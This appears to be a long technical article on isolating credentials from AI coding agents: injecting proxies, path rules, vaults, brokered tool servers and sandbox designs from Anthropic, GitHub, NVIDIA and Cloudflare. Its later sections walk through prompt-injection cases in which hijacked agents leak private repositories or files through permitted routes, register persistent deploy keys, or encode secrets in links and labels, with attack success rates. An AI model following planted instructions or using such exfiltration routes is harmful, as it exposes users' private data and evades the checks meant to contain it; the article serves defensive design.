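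A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates for its service, so it rejects the proxy's even if the sandbox trusts the authority that issued it. A few services also require the client to prove its identity with its own certificate, and that proof doesn't carry over when the proxy ends the connection and starts a new one. OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting passes such traffic through without decrypting it. The proxy then can't replace placeholders or inspect requests on that connection, so an operator has to explicitly allow the exception for any endpoint that uses a managed credential.

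Requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, contain no secret that a proxy could replace. They carry a signature instead. The client builds a string from the time and a hash of the method, path, headers and body, and then calculates:

```
key1      = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
key2      = HMAC(key1, region)
key3      = HMAC(key2, service)
key4      = HMAC(key3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(key4, string)
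```

AWS checks a request's signature by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. If a program in the sandbox signs with a placeholder secret, the signature is wrong, and changing a header afterwards doesn't fix it. The proxy has to replace the signature with one calculated from the real secret. OpenShell does this, and NVIDIA lists `curl` and AWS's Python library as supported. OpenShell can also obtain temporary AWS credentials and sign with those instead of the long-lived keys. A developer on Hacker News who had added re-signing to his own proxy found it "a bit of a pain" to reproduce the scheme exactly. Every service with its own signing scheme would need similar work.

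SSH and databases such as Redis and Postgres don't use HTTP, and Vercel found that an HTTP proxy broke connections to those two databases. Vercel built a firewall that reads the destination's name from the unencrypted start of a connection. The firewall can use that name to block unwanted destinations, but it can't add a password because it doesn't decrypt the connection.

Developers often use SSH to send code to GitHub. For SSH, Docker forwards the host's SSH agent, a signing service whose keys the sandbox can use but cannot copy. Forwarding is on by default, although sandbox packages in Docker's newest format must request it. A developer who has loaded a personal key into the SSH agent may not realise that the coding agent can use it to log in wherever the egress rules allow.

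A proxy may also be unable to inject credentials over newer web protocols. Varlock's can't inject them into WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions, or into requests to services that require HTTP/2.

### Stolen placeholders and concentrated keys

A commenter in the same discussion asked what would stop an attacker from stealing the placeholder and sending it to the proxy, which would replace it with the real key as it does for the agent. The attack works only if the attacker can reach the proxy. If the proxy accepts connections only from one sandbox on the user's own machine, an attacker elsewhere can't send it the placeholder. If it has an address on the internet, anyone who copies the address and its token can use the proxy until the token expires.

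The commenter proposed running a helper process, called a sidecar, beside the agent. The sidecar proves its identity to the proxy with a private key the agent can't read. ZenML also prefers this kind of proof for serious use, but in its demonstration the agent can read its proxy access token, which lasts for only one run. On Docker, OpenShell goes further by replacing the container's network connection with a private local socket, so the proxy can recognise a sandbox by the socket it uses. None of these measures stops an attacker who controls the agent from sending requests from inside the sandbox.

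A placeholder with a predictable name also shows an attacker which services the agent can use. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* accepts this and relies on egress rules to keep this information from leaving the sandbox.

A proxy holds many keys in one place and reads the decrypted contents of every request it changes, which may include private code and conversations with the model. Another Hacker News commenter had considered building one but did not want to share his credentials with "a black box that I know very little about". He preferred established secret stores such as HashiCorp Vault, and temporary credentials from AWS.

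Others replied that a secret store and a proxy solve different problems, because the agent can still leak any key the store gives it, even a temporary one. The two can also be used together. Docker can fetch a key from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager each time the proxy needs it, and Varlock reads from whatever store the user already has.

Still, the objection has some force, since any proxy must hold a usable key when it sends a request. A company can reduce the damage from a break-in by running a separate proxy for each agent, with only that agent's credentials. OpenShell's separate certificate authorities also limit the damage, because an attacker who stole one could impersonate websites only to a single sandbox. One well-guarded proxy is probably safer than a key in every sandbox, but the company has to patch and monitor it like any other system that holds its passwords.

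### Method and path rules

One critic of OneCLI argued that the agent could still do everything it could have done with the real key. That is true of a proxy that checks only the destination's name, except that the agent can't copy the key. ZenML acknowledges that in its demonstration, the proxy adds the token to any request to an allowed host, whatever the method or path.

A proxy that decrypts requests can also check what they ask for. The method states the kind of action, such as `GET` to read, `POST` to create or `DELETE` to remove, and the path identifies the object. A policy for the triage agent might look like this in OpenShell's format:

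```yaml
endpoints:
  - host: api.github.com
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    enforcement: enforce
    rules:
      - allow:
          method: GET
          path: /repos/company/app/issues/*
      - allow:
          method: POST
          path: /repos/company/app/issues/*/labels
      - allow:
          method: POST
          path: /repos/company/app/issues/*/comments
```

The proxy compares every request with these rules, whichever program or script produced it:

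| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| `POST /repos/company/app/issues/214/labels` | Forwarded |
| `GET /repos/company/payroll/contents/settings.env` | Refused |
| `DELETE /repos/company/app` | Refused |
| `PATCH /repos/company/app/issues/214` | Refused |

The token permits all four requests. A narrower token would also prevent the middle two, but a GitHub token that can write to issues can usually edit and close them too. In the last row, the proxy blocks such an edit. The proxy's rules are harder to evade than shell rules that match a command's text, because the proxy checks the finished request after the shell has filled in every variable.

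Such a policy blocks the deletion only if it includes both a `protocol` line and `enforcement: enforce`. Without the `protocol` line, OpenShell's proxy allows any method and path on the host. Without `enforcement: enforce`, it only logs violations by default. NVIDIA recommends starting with logging to find out which requests the agent needs, then enforcing the rules. The built-in GitHub profile in NVIDIA's earlier guide enforces its rules, but it grants read and write access to all of `api.github.com`, which is far too broad for the triage agent.

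Other products set different limits on when a credential is used. In Loganathan's example, LangSmith injects a GitHub token only for `/user` and paths that begin with `/repos/`. That excludes some account settings but includes every repository. Strands Agents ties each credential to a URL prefix, which could limit a token to one repository but not to read-only requests. The GitHub example in agentsh's *Policy Reference* denies all requests by default except `GET` requests for one organisation's repositories.

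OpenShell also checks which program opened the connection. If an operator allows only `gh` and `git` to reach GitHub, a malicious package can't contact GitHub with its own code. But the package could still run `gh` if the agent's account can, so the path rules matter more.

A request's method and path don't always show what it does. Over HTTPS, Git sends a `POST` request both to download and to upload code, and only the path differs. GitHub also has a second interface that uses the query language GraphQL. Every request to it goes to the same path, and the action is in the body. `gh` uses this interface for many commands, including `gh issue edit`, which would fail under the policy above. The agent would have to call the paths in the policy directly.

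OpenShell can inspect GraphQL requests and allow only certain operations, such as adding a comment. The rules NVIDIA documents cover an operation's type, name and top-level fields, but the request identifies the issue in an argument. An agent allowed to add comments this way could therefore comment in any repository the token covers. For a task limited to one repository, the older interface is easier to restrict.

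The policy above doesn't check the label either, because the label is in the request's body. The agent could invent a label or attach twenty, while the `add_label` tool accepts only one of three words. To make a proxy that precise, the company would have to write code to parse and check each kind of request, which is much the same work as writing the tool.

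## Brokered tool servers and agents without secrets

A company can combine a shell with tool servers. The agent runs commands in a sandbox that contains no credentials, and any operation that needs one goes through a tool server outside the sandbox. This brokered tool server can check arguments as precisely as `add_label` does, and the agent can still use compilers, tests and its own scripts.

Anthropic and GitHub have both published designs of this kind. Anthropic's Managed Agents, in public beta since April 2026, is a hosted service that runs agents for customers. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's automated build system. GitHub explained the security design of Agentic Workflows in March 2026.

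### Why Anthropic gave up the single container

Anthropic first put the whole agent in one container: the harness, the sandbox where Claude's code ran, and the session, a log of everything that had happened. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this made file edits simple and meant engineers didn't have to design interfaces between components. But if a container failed, its session was lost. A bug in the harness looked the same from outside as a dropped network packet or a dead container. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data.

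The design was also unsafe because Claude's code ran in the same environment as the credentials. An injected instruction only had to get Claude to read that environment. An attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Narrower tokens would have reduced the harm, but Anthropic did not want to rely on guesses about what Claude could not do with them, since such guesses go out of date as models improve.

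In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, through a function that takes a name and an input and returns text. If the container fails, Claude receives an error and the harness can start another container. The session log is stored separately, so a new harness can continue after a crash. Sessions that never run code no longer wait for a container, and the median time to the first response fell by about 60 per cent.

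Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports tests from inside the new sandbox. The company found that commands ran as root, the administrator account, but that gVisor, a layer that intercepts programs' requests to the operating system, separated them from the real machine. The testers removed the proxy settings, tried direct connections and requested the internal address that gives cloud machines their credentials. All of these attempts failed.

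### Exchanging a session token for a vault credential

Managed Agents stores the credentials for tool servers in a vault outside the sandbox. Suppose the triage agent uses a remote issue server. A call to it works as follows:

1. An administrator has stored the server's OAuth token in a vault. The vault's interface accepts secrets but never returns them.
2. A developer starts a session and specifies which vault it may use.
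3. Claude calls `add_label`. The call goes to a proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the credential for that server's address, and calls the server with it.
5. The server labels the issue and the result goes back to Claude.

The model, its code and the harness never receive the OAuth token. Anthropic renews expired access tokens if the vault contains a refresh token.

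The protection covers only what is in the vault. Pluto Security confirmed that an agent can read environment variables, mounted files and its own standing instructions, so a key in any of these is exposed. Anthropic had also put one token in the sandbox, for the egress proxy. Any process could read it, along with the organisation's identifier and the list of hosts the sandbox could contact. The testers had allowed one host, but the list contained six more, including the error-monitoring service Sentry and an Anthropic staging server. The proxy rejected the token when the testers tried it from another container.

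A vault also doesn't restrict which employees can use a credential. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* by hi120ki points out that everyone with an API key for a workspace can use all its vaults. If Alice stores her login for the note-taking service Notion, Bob can start a session with her vault and read her notes through the agent. To prevent this, hi120ki recommends giving only administrators access to Anthropic's console, and has published an interface that lets employees register their own credentials and matches each session to the right vault. A vault can't narrow an OAuth token's scopes either, so a token that can read and post messages keeps both permissions.

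Later in 2026, Anthropic extended vaults to command-line programs. The announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, describes a proxy that takes keys from the vault and injects them only into requests to domains the customer has approved. Notion uses this to run its command-line program alongside its MCP tools, so its agents can upload files.

### Can sandboxed code read the Git token?

Anthropic's published accounts of repository access are less clear. The April post says that Managed Agents uses a repository's access token to clone the repository when the sandbox starts, and wires the token "into the local git remote", which is Git's record of where another copy of the repository is. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

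The most literal way to do this is to put the token in the remote's address. The file `.git/config` in the clone would then contain something like this:

```
[remote "origin"]
    url = https://x-access-token:EXAMPLE-ONLY@github.com/company/app
```

Git would take the token from this line for every push and pull. Claude wouldn't need to type or see it, so in ordinary work the token would stay out of the commands, the model's context and the session log. But the file is inside the sandbox, where `git remote get-url origin` would print the token and any test script or installed package could read it. This setup would therefore protect against accidental exposure, but not against a hijacked agent.

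The post's wording could also describe a remote that points to a proxy. *Managed Agents*, a reference file in a third party's software package, appears to be a copy of Anthropic's developer guidance. It states that the token is never in the container, and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request leaves the sandbox. GitHub API requests for the attached repository take the same route. If this is accurate, sandboxed code cannot read the token.

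Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. The April post claims that the sandbox can never reach the tokens, which would be false if the remote contained a real one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, says that GitHub repository tokens are in a separate vault and that a proxy fetches them when needed. The current manual page, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, says that the token is for cloning and pushing but doesn't say where it is during a session. hi120ki understood the April post to mean that the token is embedded in the remote, yet concluded that sandboxed code can't reach credentials, which doesn't follow if the embedded token is the real one. Pluto Security's account includes no test of a mounted repository.

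The April post therefore does not establish that the token is unreadable. The later accounts make it likely, but they are descriptions by the company, or what seems to be a copy of one, rather than tests. A customer could check by mounting a test repository with a disposable token, then having the agent print the remote's address, Git's settings and the environment variables, and search the disk for the token. If the token didn't turn up, that would be good but incomplete evidence that the agent can't reach it.

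The answer matters more when the token grants broad access. Anthropic lists GitHub's `repo` scope as the minimum for cloning a private repository. On GitHub's older type of personal token, this scope grants read and write access to every private repository the user can access, so a leak at the company in the example could expose all of them. GitHub's newer tokens can be restricted to reading the contents of a single repository, which limits the damage wherever the token is kept.

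Schmid describes Google's equivalent in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026). Agents on the Gemini API run `gh` with the word "dummy" as their token, and a proxy replaces it with a real one in requests to GitHub.

### How GitHub isolates the agent

In an ordinary Actions workflow, every step runs on the same virtual machine and can access the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the new design assumes agents will try to read and write things they shouldn't.

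Unlike Anthropic, GitHub leaves the harness in the same container as the agent's shell and moves the keys out. Three trusted containers provide what the agent needs:

| Container | What it controls or holds | What the agent can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | The list of allowed domains | Contact those domains |
| MCP gateway | Keys for the tool servers | Call the tools the workflow allows |
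| Model API proxy | The key for the model provider | Send requests to the model |

An MCP gateway sits between an agent and a group of tool servers, so that one component can hold the servers' keys, filter their tools and log every call. GitHub's gateway also starts each server in its own container. In the example from GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent can read issues and search code, but the gateway blocks the tools that delete a repository or change branch protection.

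The model API proxy is needed because the harness has to contact OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider from inside the agent's container. GitHub warns that the proxy does not distinguish the harness from other code in that container, so a malicious package could run up the company's model bill, but it couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere.

Coding agents also need compilers and other programs already installed on the virtual machine. GitHub gives the container a read-only view of the machine's file system, covers selected directories with empty ones, and starts the agent in a `chroot`, which makes this restricted view look like the whole disk. Copying the programs into the container instead would duplicate set-up work and require allowing more domains through the firewall.

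The agent can still read any password in a directory that isn't hidden from it. GitHub gives two different accounts of which directories the agent can see. *Under the hood* describes mounting the whole disk and hiding parts of it. *Security Architecture* describes mounting only some system directories, but also giving the agent read and write access to the home directory. If an earlier step in a workflow signs in to a cloud service and saves the login in the home directory, the workflow's author should check whether the agent can read it.

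GitHub says it aims to give agents no access to secrets. But its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, forbids tokens that can write to GitHub while allowing the agent a read-only one. In a private repository, a read-only token is enough to copy the code.

These agents can now also read from GitHub without an MCP server, using a documented mode in which the agent runs an already authenticated `gh`. GitHub prefers this mode for its performance. As with Anthropic's Git remote, authors who use it need to check whether the token is inside or outside the container.

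### Writes that wait until the agent exits

While the agent runs, it cannot change anything on GitHub directly. To post a comment, it calls an `add_comment` tool on a server named safe outputs, which checks the call's format and adds a line like this one, slightly simplified, to a file:

```json
{"type": "add_comment", "issue": 214, "body": "Which version is this?"}
```

The agent receives a success message, although the comment has not been posted yet. After the agent exits, a second model checks the file and any code changes for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This model has no write permission, and the workflow stops unless it reports that the output is safe. It normally uses the same AI engine as the agent with different instructions, so text that deceives one may well deceive the other. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners to this step.

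A separate job with permission to write then processes each request. The specification fixes the order:

1. Check the request's format.
2. Count the requests of each type and compare the total with the workflow's limit.
3. Remove dangerous content from the text.
4. Remove links to domains that the workflow doesn't allow.
5. Check that the target repository is allowed.
6. Resolve references to other items, such as an issue that the agent wants to create in the same run.
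7. Send the request to GitHub.

A request that fails any check never reaches GitHub. The count limit applies to the whole batch, so if the workflow permits one comment and a stranger persuades the agent to write fifty, GitHub receives none of them. Requests that target another repository fail unless the author has listed that repository by its exact name.

These checks are good at controlling how many writes there are, where they go and what form they take, but weaker at judging their meaning. GitHub acknowledges that secrets in unfamiliar formats may get past the scanners, and that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. One misleading comment on the right issue would probably pass these checks.

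The trusted components must also be careful with files the agent has written. The specification describes an attack in which the agent creates a folder with its own `.git/config`, which can misidentify the folder's repository or name a program for Git to run. If a trusted process with a GitHub token then ran ordinary Git commands in that folder, it might push the attacker's code or run the attacker's program. GitHub's defences include listing the expected repositories before the agent starts, and searching for the right folder using only a Git command that reads settings without running anything.

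The specification contradicts itself about which process is at risk. Its main diagram shows the safe outputs server with no access to GitHub, but its description of this attack has the server holding a GitHub token. If the server does hold a token, the agent is less separated from the write credential than the diagram suggests.

Because writes are delayed until the agent has finished, it cannot open a pull request, wait for the tests that GitHub runs on it and then fix the failures in the same run. It would need a second run to fix them. Anthropic's agents can do all of this in one session, but a hijacked one can also make its changes before anybody has looked at them.

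### Defaults to change and work that becomes harder

Managed Agents is permissive by default. In April 2026, Pluto Security created an agent by following Anthropic's quickstart guide and got all eight built-in tools, including the shell. The agent could use them all without approval, and its sandbox could contact almost any address on the internet. Only tools from MCP servers required a person's consent. In a second guide, Pluto Security calls restricting the network the most effective single change. It also advises operators to turn off all the tools and enable only those the task needs.

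GitHub's defaults are stricter. Its compiler, which turns an author's instructions into a workflow, rejects direct write permissions and wildcard domains in its default mode. In public repositories, the gateway also prevents the agent from seeing content written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. The triage agent in the running example would never see the stranger's malicious issue, but it would also miss bug reports from other outsiders. To let the agent triage those reports, the company would have to lower this setting or have a trusted person approve each issue first.

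| | Managed Agents | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Outside the sandbox | In the agent's container |
| Changes to outside services | During the run | After the agent exits |
| Network by default | Almost unrestricted | Listed domains only |
| What operators mostly have to do | Tighten the defaults | Loosen them where the task requires it |

Customers of Managed Agents must trust Anthropic with the harness, the vault and the proxies. The egress proxy decrypts outgoing traffic, so Anthropic can read it. hi120ki adds that customers cannot install their own software in Anthropic's cloud to monitor processes inside the sandbox.

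GitHub's design relies on the virtual machine, Docker and the three trusted containers. The gateway starts tool servers through Docker's control socket, and a program that controls this socket can usually take over the whole machine. A flaw that let the agent run code in the gateway could therefore undo most of the other protections.

Tighter settings also make agents less useful. Without access to package registries, an agent can't install a library it needs. Requiring approval for each shell command is safe but impractical for an overnight job. Pluto Security accepts that some work needs a shell without approvals, and for that work it recommends tighter network rules, fewer mounted files and monitoring.

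### Code that calls tools through bindings

A model can also write programs without having a general shell. Cloudflare introduced such a design in September 2025 under the name Code Mode, and Anthropic described a related one that November in an article on code execution with MCP. Instead of calling tools one at a time, the model writes a short program that calls them as functions:

```ts
const issues = await tracker.listIssues({ state: "open" });
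for (const issue of issues) {
  if (issue.body.includes("Segmentation fault")) {
    await tracker.addLabel({ issue: issue.number, label: "bug" });
  }
}
```

Here `tracker` is a binding, an object the platform gives the program for using a particular service. When the program calls `addLabel`, the platform passes the call to a trusted process outside the program, which has the credential and contacts the tool server. Even if the program prints everything it can access, the output won't contain the credential.

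In Code Mode, the program runs in an isolate, a small compartment inside a JavaScript engine, with general internet access turned off. It can reach outside the isolate only through bindings, which are the permitted functions it is given. It can't start `gh`, open a saved login or inspect another process. A general shell in a sandbox can do all of these things to whatever the sandbox contains, so its safety depends on someone removing every secret and closing every unwanted route.

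The list still has to be narrow, because a binding that accepts any web address or database query has the same weakness as the generic tools on an MCP server. A loop can also make thousands of calls in seconds, and a user who approves the whole program may not notice. The tool server therefore has to check each call and limit how many it accepts.

Anthropic's version presents the tools as files in a code execution environment. If that environment is an ordinary sandbox with a shell, the program may be able to do much more than call the tools, so the protection again depends on the sandbox.

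Both versions reduce the amount of text the model reads. The program above searches every open issue, but the model sees only what the program returns. An instruction hidden in an issue can't influence the model if the text never enters its context. But data can also move from one service to another without appearing in the transcript, so investigators would need logs from the tool servers.

An isolate cannot replace a shell for most software development, which needs compilers, package managers and test programs. Cloudflare's Managed Agents integration lets users choose an isolate or a microVM, a small virtual machine that can run ordinary programs, for each agent. Cloudflare also offers tools that reach its storage and databases through bindings. The triage agent could work well in an isolate, but an agent that fixes the bugs would need the microVM.

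### Self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels

Since May 2026, Managed Agents customers have been able to run the sandbox on their own machines or with a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents: self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels* explains that the harness stays with Anthropic while commands run inside the customer's network.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the customer runs a worker, a program that collects sessions from a queue, carries out Claude's tool calls and sends back the results. Files stay on the customer's machines unless a tool call returns their contents, which then go to Anthropic for the model to read.

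This arrangement can put a secret back on the machine where the agent's commands run. The worker needs an environment key to use the queue, and in Anthropic's quickstart the user loads it into an environment variable on that machine. If the commands run under the worker's account, they can probably read it. On the same page, Anthropic tells users to keep their main Claude API key off the machine because tool calls could read it.

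The environment key gives less access than the main key, but it can collect work from the environment's queue and send results back to sessions, so a thief might see other users' sessions or send them false results. Anthropic's *Security model* recommends storing the key in a secrets manager and using separate environments for users who don't trust each other. A worker can also use a secret limited to one session instead of the key. The customer has to set up these protections, and Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for egress rules and for separating commands inside the sandbox.

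Self-hosted sandboxes also can't use Anthropic's GitHub repository mounting, and a session that requests it fails. A customer who wants the agent to push code has to arrange access separately. The easy way is to clone with a token in the remote's URL, but that would expose the token just as in the literal reading of Anthropic's April post. Some sandbox providers offer a safer way, such as Vercel's firewall, which adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox.

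Anthropic introduced MCP tunnels at the same time, as a research preview. They connect its service to tool servers inside a private network. The customer runs a gateway that opens an outbound connection, so the customer's firewall need not accept inbound connections. Anthropic then sends MCP requests through this connection. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* specifies that requests stay encrypted until they reach a proxy in the customer's network. Cloudflare carries the traffic and, according to Anthropic, can see its timing and volume but not its contents. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar product for ChatGPT and Codex.

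A tunnel protects a request on its way to the tool server but does not check whether the request should be carried out. If a hijacked agent calls a tool that deletes records, the tunnel still delivers the call. Anthropic therefore advises customers to expose only the tools and data each server needs.

Customers can avoid the tunnel by having the worker offer an internal MCP server's tools. According to Anthropic, a server that runs inside the sandbox has the worker's permissions. Unless the customer runs the server and the agent's shell under separate accounts, the shell may be able to read the server's key. A local tool server on a developer's laptop has the same problem.

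VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* says self-hosted sandboxes and tunnels move control of credentials to the network boundary. That is true only if the customer also uses a vault or an injecting proxy, because moving a sandbox to another network doesn't remove the keys inside it. Anthropic has since added an option to run the whole Managed Agents service on the customer's own infrastructure. Customers who choose it need to trust Anthropic's cloud less but must protect more of the system themselves.

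## What prompt injection can still do

Proxies and brokered tool servers keep credentials away from an agent, but the agent still reads text from strangers and can act on it. How much the separation helps depends on what the attacker wants.

This section assumes that the attacker can write something the agent will read, such as an issue, a web page or an error message, but cannot log in to the company's accounts or run programs on its machines. The attacker can therefore act only through the agent.

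### Four goals

Some attackers want the credential itself, because a copy keeps working after the agent has stopped. Hiding the token from the agent prevents this theft, but only for credentials moved out of the agent's reach. A database password left in a project file is as easy to steal as before.

An attacker may instead want to use the agent's authority, for example to delete a repository or merge a change. Hiding the token doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still act through the running agent, within whatever limits the proxy or tool server sets.

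Prompt injection can also target private data. Hiding the credential prevents the agent from leaking it, but the agent could still send out any source code, customer records and messages it can read. A company can revoke a stolen token within minutes but has no equivalent way to undo a leak of its source code.

An attacker may also want to leave something behind that works after the session ends, such as a malicious tool server in the agent's settings. A stolen token would serve the same purpose. Hiding the token prevents that theft, but a hijacked agent can sometimes create another credential. On GitHub, a token with administrative rights over a repository can register a deploy key, which gives whoever holds the matching private key access to that repository. If the triage agent's token has those rights and the proxy forwards any request, the stranger could have the agent register the stranger's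 own key and still have access the next day, without ever seeing the token.

Changes to code can last even longer. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants instructions in test output for a coding agent to replace a program's key for signing login tokens with the attacker's key. If the agent does so and someone accepts the change, the attacker can forge logins. The agent needs no outside credential and contacts no suspicious address, because it only edits an ordinary source file, as coding agents routinely do.

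### Private code in a public comment

Suppose the stranger's issue asks the triage agent to copy a file from the company's private payroll repository into a comment on the public one. The agent needs two requests:

```
GET  /repos/company/payroll/contents/rates.py
POST /repos/company/app/issues/214/comments
```

If the agent has only the labelling and commenting tools, the attack fails at the first request, because neither tool can read the file.

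If the agent instead has a shell, and a proxy adds the broad token to any request for `api.github.com`, both requests succeed. The token stays secret, so a scan for leaked credentials would find nothing.

Path rules or a narrower token would block the first request. Neither would help if a developer had already copied the payroll code into the agent's working folder, because the agent would not need to make that request.

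Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a real version of this attack, which the security company demonstrated that May. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for the agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. Claude 4 Opus read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

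The attack used only calls that the server offered and the token permitted. It did not exploit a bug in the server's code, and the attacker did not need to see the token. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking carefully what they approve. The researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead.

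Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. After the agent has read an issue in `app`, any call that names `payroll` fails. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. It checks only calls that pass through monitoring software the company sells, so an agent that also had a shell with `gh` could bypass it.

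Invariant Labs reports no change to the GitHub server in response to the attack. GitHub's later Agentic Workflows interrupts this kind of attack by hiding outsiders' posts from the agent by default and checking the agent's posts before publishing them. People who connect another agent to GitHub with a broad token have to set up similar limits themselves.

### The confused deputy as a test

In both attacks the agent is a confused deputy. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

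Bouras and colleagues describe how the confusion arises in a coding agent. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model supplies the names of the files, commands or repositories the harness uses them on. A stranger whose text influences the model can therefore influence those names.

One way to check a configuration before using it is to ask, for each argument the model can set, what would happen if a stranger chose the value. With `add_label`, the stranger could choose an issue number and one of three labels, so the worst result is a wrong label. With a proxy that accepts any path on GitHub, the stranger could perform any operation the token allows on any of 40 repositories.

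The test measures what a hijacked agent could reach, but it doesn't detect hijacking, because strangers are supposed to influence a triage agent to some extent. For example, a crash report should lead the agent to add the label "bug". The test also helps little with free text. The company has to let the agent write comments, and the agent can post a false or insulting comment on the right issue without touching the wrong repository or using any excess authority.

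### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test for data theft. He warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside.

If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can use that content to make the agent collect private data and send it out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that GitHub's MCP server provided all three capabilities by itself. Users can also combine them without noticing when they use tools from different sources, since one tool may read mail and another may open web pages.

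The triage agent must read strangers' issues and post public comments, so it already has two of the three capabilities that data theft requires. The company can prevent data theft only by keeping private data away from the agent, as the two-tool server for the public repository does. If a proxy only hides the broad token, the agent can still read the private repositories. A coding agent with a shell on a developer's laptop usually has all three capabilities, since it can read private files, install other people's packages and use the network.

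The trifecta doesn't cover destructive actions. An agent that reads issues and can delete a public repository may pass the test because it has no private data to steal, but a stranger could still get it to delete the repository.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

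- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete things already has two of them, because deletion is a change of state.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", but the rule itself is meant only to avoid "the highest impact consequences" of injection. An agent that processes strangers' text and changes state could still delete a public repository or post fifty misleading comments. The rule forbids this if the company counts its public repository as a sensitive system, and careful people could disagree about whether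 it is one.

The exception for supervised agents is weak too, because people approve too much. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test, published by Anthropic, of 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the participants refused it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides most approvals, would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands, which still lets through about one in nine.

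### How data leaves through an allowed destination

Willison usually recommends removing outside communication from the trifecta, since an agent often needs the other two parts. Egress rules are the obvious way to do this, but most of them check only the destination address, not whose account at that address will receive the data.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that prompt injection could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, leak a user's files. By default the agent could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor planted instructions containing an API key for the attacker's account, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to Anthropic, where the attacker could download them.

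An injecting proxy could help if it replaced the key in every request to Anthropic, because the files would then end up in the user's own account. A proxy that replaces only placeholders would leave the attacker's key in the request and let the upload through.

Willison has collected several other cases in which a permitted route carried data out:

| Product | Permitted route | How it carried the data |
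|---|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity editor | A site on the default list of allowed domains | The site lets anyone set up an address and record the requests it receives |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images from an approved domain | The domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Mail to the user's own inbox | Images in the message loaded from an outside server when the user opened it |

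An agent can leak data through its choice of links, even if it can't make up its own addresses. Claude's tool for fetching web pages accepted an address only if the user had entered it, a search had returned it or, as it turned out, a page the tool had already fetched had linked to it. The agent therefore couldn't add a secret to an address it had made up. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had a separate link for each letter. The agent spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

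Even labels could carry data in this way. A choice among three labels conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the triage agent could read a 160-bit key and a stranger could persuade it to encode the key in its labels, 101 issues would be enough to reveal the key. The company would probably notice a hundred strange labels, but restricting a tool's arguments doesn't remove the need to keep private data away from the agent.

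OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests with fixed rules that don't rely on a model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still enter the conversation and affect the answers, and that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful.

### How often planted instructions succeed

In experiments, prompt injection attacks on coding agents have had success rates from zero to nearly 100 per cent, largely because of differences in the models, the harness and the wording of the attack.

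In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two code editors with built-in agents. They wrote 314 sets of instructions based on a public catalogue of hackers' techniques and placed them in rule files, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code. They then asked the agents to tidy up a project according to the rules, with automatic approval turned on so the agents could run commands without asking.

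| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

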